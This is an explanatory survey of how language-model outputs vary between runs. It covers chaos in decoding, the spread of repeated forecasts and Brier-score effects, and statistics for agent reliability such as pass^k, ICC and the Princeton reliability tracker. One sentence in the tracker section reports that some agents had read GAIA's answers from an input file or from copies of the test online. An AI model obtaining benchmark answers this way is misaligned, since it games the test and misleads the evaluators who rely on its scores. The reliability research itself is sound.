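In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used this method on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They added random perturbations of a fixed size to a prompt's embeddings, generated text greedily, and tracked the distance between the model's internal states in different runs.

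About 90% of the pairs showed the same pattern. At first both runs picked the same tokens. The perturbation was still present in the internal states, but it did not grow steadily and sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance between the runs rose in large jumps until it levelled off. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that an overall Lyapunov exponent cannot be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete, and they propose counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

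The difference doesn't build up while the tokens agree, because at each step information passes up through a fixed number of layers and only the chosen token returns to the bottom. A difference in the prompt can therefore pass through at most that many layers, however many tokens the model has written. A learned weather model instead sends its whole slightly altered state back through the network at every step of a rollout, so the changes can keep compounding.

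Another of their experiments, which limited how many earlier tokens the model could use, fits this explanation. With a medium-length window, the two runs never diverged, because the perturbed prompt dropped out of the window once identical new tokens had filled it. With a long window, the prompt stayed available and the runs eventually diverged. The perturbation seems to last because the model keeps using the prompt, not because the perturbation grows on its own.

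This also suggests that making a perturbation ten times smaller keeps two runs identical ten times as long. Suppose that the two best scores are less than 0.1 apart at 1% of the steps, and that gaps of all sizes below 0.1 are equally common. A perturbation that narrows every gap by 0.01 then changes about one token in 1,000, and one that narrows every gap by 0.001 changes about one in 10,000. In a chaotic system with a constant growth rate, the tenfold reduction would only add a fixed number of steps before the runs differ. Measuring the time to the first difference over a wide range of perturbation sizes would show which rule holds. The main runs of Jaca and colleagues used sizes between 0.00025 and 0.0005, too narrow a range to show this.

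The strict Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast vanishingly small differences grow, is of little use for text generated by greedy decoding. For a text of a given length, a small enough difference changes no tokens unless two tokens are exactly tied for the highest score. Small changes can alter what a model writes, but exponential growth doesn't describe how.

Jaca and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as signs of chaos. They point out that the internal states return to similar regions in patterns that resemble those of Lorenz's three-variable system, and that the paths seem to have a fractal structure. The runs also separated more gradually when they compared whole sentences instead of single tokens. This evidence is weaker, because similar-looking patterns can have different causes and averaging over a sentence smooths out a sudden jump. The results on diverging texts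 also come from a single small model.

Lorenz's argument that irregular motion must be unstable doesn't apply to text generators, because it covers only systems that return close to an earlier state. As Farid points out, a text generator's state is the whole text so far, which gets longer with every token and so never returns to an earlier state.

Farid's review correctly says that researchers have measured the divergence of nearby texts, citing Jaca and colleagues, but measuring divergence is not the same as measuring a Lyapunov exponent. Some published exponents also describe a process other than text generation. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) found values close to zero in networks that performed well, but they measured how a difference changes when a network repeatedly applies the same layer to one input, with no new token added between repetitions.

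### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Some newer methods feed the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model at each step instead of picking a single token. If one token has an embedding of 1 and a probability of 60%, and another has an embedding of 3 and a probability of 40%, the next input is 1.8. Even a tiny change in the probabilities changes the next input, so differences can compound from step to step as they do in a weather model.

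Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such loops in 15 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new average replaced the previous one, so the input never got longer. He varied the temperature and also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to their internal state. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated a short sequence or wandered without repeating, with positive Lyapunov exponents.

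The exponents are estimates from runs of limited length. In one detailed map of the smallest model, 30% of the settings counted as chaotic. When Jones ran a random sample of these for 100,000 steps, 74% of the sample still counted as chaotic.

His formula for the growth of a small difference connects these loops to the near ties in ordinary text. The growth in one step is the product of 1/T, the sensitivity of the network, and the spread of the token embeddings under the current probabilities. With two candidate tokens of probability p and 1 − p, the spread is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the tokens are tied but only about 0.01 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Differences therefore grow most where the candidate tokens have similar probabilities.

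Jones then changed only how the computer grouped requests into a batch, while using 64-bit numbers with about 16 significant digits. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic loops separated at about the time expected from their exponents. If the exponent were 0.1 per step, for example, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ would grow to 1 after ln(10¹⁶)/0.1, or about 370 steps. Doubling the number of digits would delay this only to about 740 steps.

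Jones's measurements of chaos are good, but he says that ordinary sampling with a growing context is a different system. His results matter most for methods that feed continuous values back into a model. In a chaotic loop of this kind, higher precision only delays the divergence between runs. For ordinary greedy text, FP32 kept nearly all of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers identical from start to finish.

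## How much a language model's forecast of an event changes when it is asked again

A language model can answer the same prompt twice, differ in almost every sentence, and still reach the same conclusion. When the answers are forecasts, differences between their conclusions are easy to measure because each answer ends in a number. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), for example, a model is prompted to reason about a question and finish with a line such as "Forecast: 40%".

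### Where the number comes from

After a language model has reasoned about an event, the number it gives as its forecast is usually drawn at random. Suppose it has a 50% chance of writing 60, a 30% chance of writing 70 and a 20% chance of writing 40. One run in five will then forecast 40%, even if the evidence and reasoning are identical. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) avoided this draw by averaging all the candidate numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For the example above, the average is 59%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. They also set the temperature of their model, GPT-4o, to its minimum, and its forecasts stayed within 1% from run to run. But averaging removes only the randomness of the final draw. If the model reasons differently in another run, the probabilities of the candidate numbers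 will change.

Web search adds steps before the forecast at which runs can differ. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), the model writes five search queries, and the program retrieves the 20 closest matches. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, summarises up to ten of those rated 4 or higher, and writes five forecasts, of which the program takes the median. A slightly different query can bring up a different article, and an article rated 3 instead of 4 is not summarised.

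In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much the choice of evidence affects a forecast. They asked four systems whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026, and got forecasts of 75%, 45%, 43% and 19%. The price did not close above $300. The system that forecast 75% relied on the share's upward trend and a record high six days earlier. The 19% forecast came from the researchers' own system, AuditForecast, which starts from a formula where it can.

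AuditForecast started with an overnight price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%. The price had to rise by 1.1%, or 0.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of 23.6% under a bell curve. Starting from the previous day's close of $297.84, the same formula gives 32%. The source of the typical movement matters less, since the 1.47% implied by recent prices gives 23% and the 1.59% implied by option prices gives 24%. AuditForecast then multiplied the odds by one factor for each of three further pieces of evidence, which lowered the forecast to 19%.

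### Repeated runs of the same question

Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast five times on each of 50 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The standard deviation was below 10 points for 94–96% of the questions.

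The fixed procedure probably helps keep forecasts similar from run to run. In an analysis of questions about share prices, AuditForecast used the same type of formula for 91.8% of its forecasts, although it drew on different data sources. But the stability test covered only AuditForecast, so it doesn't show how much a less structured agent would have varied. Some judgements also differed between runs. In 86–88% of cases where several runs cited the same piece of evidence in different words, their judgements of whether it made the event more likely matched.

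The average change also depends on the mix of questions. If Apple's shares had cost $250 the day before, every run would have put the chance of a close above $300 near zero, so the forecasts would hardly have differed. If half the questions in a test are this easy and forecasts on the other half change by 8 points, the average change is about 4 points.

*The Corroboration Illusion* reports larger differences for a much smaller model, with seven billion weights. Forecasts from two runs with different seeds differed by 6 points on average, and 12% flipped between yes and no. Each forecast was the median of five answers, so single answers would probably have varied more.

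A much larger repeat study concerns survey answers instead of events. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 predict how finance chiefs of public companies had rated their optimism about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each of 6,075 cases three times. The standard deviation within a case averaged 2.2 points, and about 96% of the variance lay between cases. This share is

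B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between cases and W is the variance between runs of the same case. The published figures imply that B is about 258 and W about 11. If the cases had differed from each other half as much, B would be about 65 and the share would fall to 85%, although the runs would be just as steady as before.

The prompts also made the predictions steadier. If an executive had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included those answers, the model's earlier predictions for that person, and an instruction to treat the past answers as a strong guide. Although steady, the predictions explained only about 27% of the variance in the executives' real answers. Graham and colleagues warn that the same prompts will probably give different numbers later, because the vendor can change the model behind the name "GPT-5.4" without notice.

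### The Brier score

To find out whether averaging several runs improves a forecast, researchers need a measure of accuracy. The usual one is the Brier score,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

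*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model knows about individual questions. If only 10% of the events in a test happen, answering 10% every time scores 0.09. The paper therefore also splits the score into three parts. Suppose a model forecasts 20% for half of the questions and 80% for the other half, and the events happen 30% and 70% of the time, respectively. Half of all the events happen, so the starting value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Telling the two groups apart subtracts 0.2² = 0.04, because each group's frequency is 20 points from the overall 50%. The forecasts are off by 10 points in each group, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 and gives a score of 0.22.

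Search can greatly improve a forecasting system's Brier score, for which lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines several forecasting runs. On 64 live prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%.

### What averaging removes

As with retrained time-series models, averaging several runs reduces only the random part of the error, not the part that all runs share. If a model's forecasts for one question have a variance of v across runs, averaging n independent runs reduces the random part of the expected squared error from v to v/n. For example, if two runs forecast 50% and 70% for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.17. The averaged forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of the two forecasts.

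Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.1 with web search ten times on 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. Averaging the ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of v, the variance between runs, so v was about 0.011, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to two other tests, including a 965-question test from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), and treats the median as if it were a mean.

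| Source | One forecast | Combined forecast | Implied standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster* | 0.1182 | 0.1140 (mean of 10) | About 7 points |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 0.1648 | 0.1610 (median of 5) | About 7 points |
| Yuan, Alur and colleagues | 0.1517 | 0.1417 (mean of 10) | About 10 points |

These figures weight questions with large differences more heavily than AuditForecast's plain average of 4 points does, so part of the gap comes from the method of calculation.

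The formula also shows why a few runs are enough. Averaging five runs removes 80% of the random part, and averaging an unlimited number would only have lowered GPT-5.1's score to about 0.141. The AIA team drew repeatedly from 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 harder questions and also found that scores improved sharply up to five runs and modestly from five to 15.

Scores based on single runs are also uncertain. *AIA Forecaster* reports two scores on the same benchmark, 0.1182 and 0.1199, each based on one randomly chosen forecast per question. The difference is presumably due to the random choice, and it is 40% as large as the gain from averaging ten runs.

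### Errors that forecasts share

The AIA team noticed that its system's forecasts clustered too close to 50%, a fault that averaging can't correct. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, improved the score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better), a larger gain than averaging had brought. But the same correction made GPT-5.1's score 1.7% worse in the tests of Yuan, Alur and colleagues, so it makes sense to check a system for this bias before applying the correction.

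Combining different models may help if their errors differ, but often they don't differ much. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches and gave very similar probabilities. On a three-outcome version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and the combined forecast was only 0.0047 better than the average model. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models' forecasts scored 0.219, no better than the best single model at 0.217. The market price scored 0.176, and mixing in the models' forecasts did not improve that score.

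Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found more benefit from mixing models. They ran five models three times each on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. They had collected the evidence in advance, so differences between runs could not come from search. They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with no more than three from any one model.

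The best team had two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers scored teams on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third-best model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. However, the researchers picked the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so Grok 4's larger effect may be partly luck.

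Disagreement between runs can also show where a forecast needs more evidence. In one version of the AIA system, another model reads ten forecasts, searches the web for facts that would settle their disagreements, and replaces the average only if it is highly confident. This version scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the plain average (lower is better). Having a model read the ten forecasts and pick the one it judged best gave 0.1191.

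### Rewording a question

A forecast should not change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this rule and nine others in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by asking models logically related questions one at a time. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. If one event implies another, it can't be more likely than the other. The probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P must equal the probability that both happen.

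They measure violations by the profit a trader could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with a promise to pay $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, their exact measure is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

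Forecasts of 50% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't give V ≈ 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from summing to 100%, but V is almost six times as large, because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 changes the odds a lot.

Paleka and colleagues allow this tolerance because a model's answers vary even when the question is the same. Run-to-run variability can still cause many failures. Suppose a model's answers to a question and its negation average exactly 50% each. If each answer has a standard deviation of 4 points, their sum differs from 100% by at least 10 points about 8% of the time, and if the standard deviation is 10 points, this happens 48% of the time. To measure the effect of wording, an experimenter therefore also has to repeat the original question unchanged.

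Averaging forecasts over repeated runs reduces random violations of the negation rule but not lasting ones. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 cut the squared error in the rule by 76%, from 0.047 to 0.011. By the earlier formula, averaging an unlimited number of runs would leave 0.007, so the forecasts for an event and its negation would still typically add up to about 8 percentage points above or below 100%.

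Yuan, Alur and colleagues also tested sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, such as the possible winners of an election. Averaging runs reduced the squared error for these sets by only 21%, from 0.224 to 0.176. An unlimited number of runs would leave 0.171, which means the probabilities in a set would still typically miss a total of 100% by about 41 percentage points. GPT-5.1 forecast each outcome separately, and if it gives each of five candidates a 30% chance in every run, the averages will still add up to 150%.

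### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. For some consistency checks, such as the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others hardly predicted accuracy. This may be because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

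Making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate, even if more consistent models tend to be more accurate. When researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts followed the consistency rules used in the adjustment more closely, but they didn't follow other rules more closely or become more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues give the example of a candidate who is forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast worse and the second better, and the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025. This kind of correction can never raise the total squared error over a set of related questions,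 because the actual outcomes never contradict each other, but it can raise the error on the one question that a user cares about.

On the ForecastBench questions, the smallest correction removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%, less than half the gain from averaging ten runs. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. The researchers also trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the reasoning behind all the related ones. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82–90%.

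The trained model's better accuracy doesn't seem to come from consistency. A version trained without any penalty for contradictions improved the Brier score by 9.7%, although it removed far fewer violations. Without the reasoning texts, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from looking at the evidence again. The trained model was more accurate than a plain average of ten runs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

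## Measuring how consistently an AI agent performs the same task

When a language model repeats a forecast, its two answers may differ by a few percentage points. Most tests of AI agents, however, record only whether the agent passed or failed, so researchers measure consistency by having the agent attempt each task several times from the same starting point and counting the passes.

### Three success rates

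Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which every attempt must succeed.

If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass^k is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since nobody knows p, researchers run the task n times, count c successes and estimate

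pass@1 = c/n, pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose three of five runs succeed and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

A simpler estimate of pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ, but it is too high on average. With p = 0.6 and five runs, it averages 0.408 for k = 2, while the true value is 0.36. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) still uses it, with 20 runs per task, because the other formula gives zero whenever c is smaller than k, so it can't distinguish between agents that rarely succeed.

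Both formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if each attempt leaves the outside world unchanged for the next. If an agent cancels a booking in its first attempt, the booking will be missing in its second unless someone restores the database.

If all runs of a task succeed, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove the agent will always succeed. An agent with a 55% chance of solving a task passes five runs in a row about 5% of the time.

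### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.078 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.990 |

For B, pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If a program can check the result, B is the better agent, because it solves almost every task within five tries, while retrying never helps A. A is easier to use safely when nobody checks the result, because its owner can learn which four tasks to give to a person.

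Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on tasks in a desktop environment. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

A small gap between the two measures can mean that an agent fails consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks in one group at least once in three attempts, and 15 of them in all three. In another group of 18 tasks, the gap was zero because the model failed every task on every attempt.

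### Splitting the variance

Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its results on that task have a variance of p(1 − p). The average of this quantity over all tasks is the within-task variance, σ_w². The variance of p from task to task is the between-task variance, σ_b². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total, as in the study of finance chiefs' survey answers:

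ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Agent A has a between-task variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and no within-task variance, so its ICC is 1. Agent B has no between-task variance and a within-task variance of 0.24, so its ICC is 0. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each of five tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of the other five also scores 60% on average. Its between-task variance is 0.09 and its within-task variance is 0.15, so its ICC is 0.375.

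The within-task variance also gives the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. For a task with pass probability p, the chance that one run passes and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). The average over all tasks is 2σ_w², or 48% for agent B.

*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate individual parts of a user interface, shows that a total score can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. In one of its modes, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs over 278 tasks, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time. Of these, 24 changed from success to failure and 24 from failure to success. The within-task variance is half of 17.3%, or about 0.087, and the ICC is about 0.65.

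Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, calculations and multi-step reasoning. The table shows their results for the 26 hardest questions. The within-question variance and the last row are derived from their published figures.

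| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Between-question variance | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| Within-question variance | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| ICC | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| Chance that two runs differ | 9% | 19% |

Two runs of GPT-5 on the same question were about twice as likely to disagree as two runs of GPT-4o, although Mustahsan and colleagues take GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it is more consistent. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its results had little room to vary, either between questions or between runs. The ICC measures how well a single run separates tasks the agent can do from those it can't. The within-task variance is a better guide to how often a second attempt would end differently.

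Their formula also overstates the ICC when there are few runs. It estimates σ_b² as the variance of the tasks' average scores, which with T runs per task also includes σ_w²/T of random noise. With two runs per task, agent B would appear to have an ICC of about 0.33 instead of 0 (0.12/(0.12 + 0.24)). This explains why GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Subtracting the estimated noise, σ_w²/T, from the variance of the average scores largely removes the bias.

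### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Researchers compare two agents, or one agent before and after a change, by using the same tasks each time and checking which results differ. That way, differences in task difficulty do not affect the comparison.

McNemar's test uses one yes-or-no result per task. If b tasks improved and d got worse, it calculates

χ² = (b − d)² / (b + d).

If the change had no real effect, each task whose result changed is as likely to have improved as to have got worse. The number of improvements minus the number of setbacks, b − d, then has a variance of b + d, so χ² = (b − d)²/(b + d) is about 1 on average and exceeds 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With 30 improvements and 14 setbacks, χ² is 16²/44 = 5.8, which is good evidence of a real improvement. With 100 improvements and 84 setbacks, the net gain is still 16 tasks, but χ² is only 1.4. An agent whose results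 vary a lot between runs therefore needs a larger net gain to pass the test.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as solved in this test only if every run succeeded, so an improvement from one success in three runs to two doesn't count. They therefore also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task. This second test excludes tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the improvements.

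Suppose the number of successes changed by +2, +1, +1 and −1 on four tasks. Ignoring sign, the three smallest changes are tied for ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets rank 2, and the largest gets rank 4. The ranks of the improvements add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 out of a total of 10, when about 5 would be expected by chance. Four tasks are far too few to rule out luck, but the same pattern over a hundred tasks would be convincing.

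The two tests can disagree. When the researchers made the task instructions clearer for the model Kimi, nine more tasks became fully reliable than stopped being so, but this difference was not statistically significant. The average number of successes in three runs rose by 0.14 per task, which was significant under the Wilcoxon test.

### How many runs are needed

On a fixed set of N tasks, the score from one run of the whole benchmark has a variance of σ_w²/N. Averaging T runs divides this by T. The difference between two equally variable agents has twice the variance of one agent's average, so its standard error is

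√(2σ_w² / (NT)).

As with training seeds, a true difference Δ must be about 3.24 standard errors for a 90% chance of detecting it. Solving for T gives

T = 21σ_w² / (NΔ²).

The number of runs grows with 1/Δ² because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Detecting a difference half as large requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many runs. With 500 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.10, each agent needs three runs to detect a difference of 4 percentage points, 11 runs for 2 points and 42 runs for 1 point.

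Running the same tasks more times can't show how an agent would do on other tasks. When the average score is used to estimate performance on other tasks, its variance is σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NT), where N is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. Increasing T shrinks only the second term. After five runs of ten tasks, agent B's score has a standard error of √(0.24/50), or 7 points. Agent A's is √(0.24/10), or 15 points, because its four extra runs only repeated the results of the first.

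Mustahsan and colleagues advise spending a fixed budget on as many different tasks as possible. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This works well for estimating average accuracy, but measuring consistency requires at least two runs per task.

### The Princeton reliability study

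Pass rates don't measure how an agent reached its result or what it cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The study first appeared in February 2026 and now covers 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5.

The study used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so for those models the differences between runs came from sources other than random sampling. They warn that agents set to a higher temperature for better accuracy might be less consistent.

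Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if two differ. Agent A would score 1. Agent B would score 0.04 with unlimited runs, but about 0.23 with five, because small samples are often lopsided by chance.

The first version of the study used a different formula, which divided the sample variance of the five results by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted this ratio from 1. For five pass-or-fail results, the usual sample variance is 5/4 times p̂(1 − p̂), so the ratio was 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed. The result was −0.25, which the program raised to zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, whether it passed three times or four. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

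Trajectory consistency has two parts. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, regardless of order. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the proportions match and 1 if the runs share no type of action. The second compares the order of actions. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. The score for each part is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

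Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, while another reads, searches, edits and tests. Both contain the same actions, so they score 1 on the first part, which compares types of action. Changing two of the four actions turns one sequence into the other, so they score 0.5 on the second part, which compares order. Every agent in the study scored higher on the types of action than on their order.

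Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as time, money and tool calls. If the standard deviation is on average half the mean, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The measure uses only successful runs, so that an agent that gives up early doesn't count as efficient.

For robustness, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. They made three kinds of change:

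- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction.
- They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example with an authentication error.
- They changed the names and data formats that the tools used.

Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well but differed more in how they handled paraphrases. The cap makes the scores slightly too low because an agent loses points for doing worse under altered conditions but gains none for doing better by luck.

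### Why reliability appears to lag behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence that it succeeded. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

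Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The team also blocked agents' access to GAIA's answers, which some had been able to read in an input file or on websites hosting copies of the test.

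Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This contrast is partly due to how reliability is scored. An agent that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability, even though that confidence is uninformative, so reliability scores start well above zero. Distance from a perfect score is a fairer comparison. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, while its reliability score is about half as far from 1. Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than the two ranges suggest.

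Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that fails almost every task is very consistent because it gets the same result on nearly every run. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than every agent with an accuracy between 27% and 72%. The four agents above 74% accuracy score between 0.81 and 0.87. The researchers suggest that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones because larger models have more ways to solve a task, but some of the smaller models may just fail the same tasks every time.

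For each benchmark, the study used one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold could give different results, and 26 airline tasks are too few to separate closely matched models. The finding that accuracy alone doesn't determine reliability is well supported, but the exact rate of progress depends on how the researchers defined the score.

### Borderline tasks

Within-task variance is largest when an agent has about an even chance of success. It is 0.25 when the probability of success is 0.5, and less than 0.05 when the probability is 0.95. Most of the variation in a benchmark score therefore tends to come from tasks the agent can do only some of the time.

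*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, an October 2026 audit by Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, measured run-to-run consistency on long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs of each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Based on the published pass rate, it passed the other 12 in about 40% of their runs. If all 24 tasks had been equally difficult, the agent would have passed only about four of them every time, so the variation was concentrated in some of the tasks.

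The graders also gave partial scores. The audit split the variance of these scores into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks, so differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the total. The standard deviation across runs was 0.007 for the median task, but 0.350 for the 22 tasks whose result changed between pass, partial and fail.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found a larger share of unstable tasks. They gave a coding agent 16 tasks, each with a relaxed and a mildly rude simulated user, for a total of 32 test points. They ran the agent five times with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model they chose because it was likely to expose variation.

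| Runs passed | Test points |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 15 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 5 |
| 1 of 5 | 3 |
| 0 of 5 | 1 |

Half of the points were unstable, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the unstable points as a small set. The counts imply an ICC of only about 0.37. Yet the agent's overall quality score hardly changed between runs (mean 67.28 out of 100, standard deviation 0.94). If the points vary independently, the number of passes should typically change by about two from run to run, which changes the pass rate by about 6 percentage points. Passing the formal checks makes up only a sixth of the quality score, so this adds only about one point of variation to the score.

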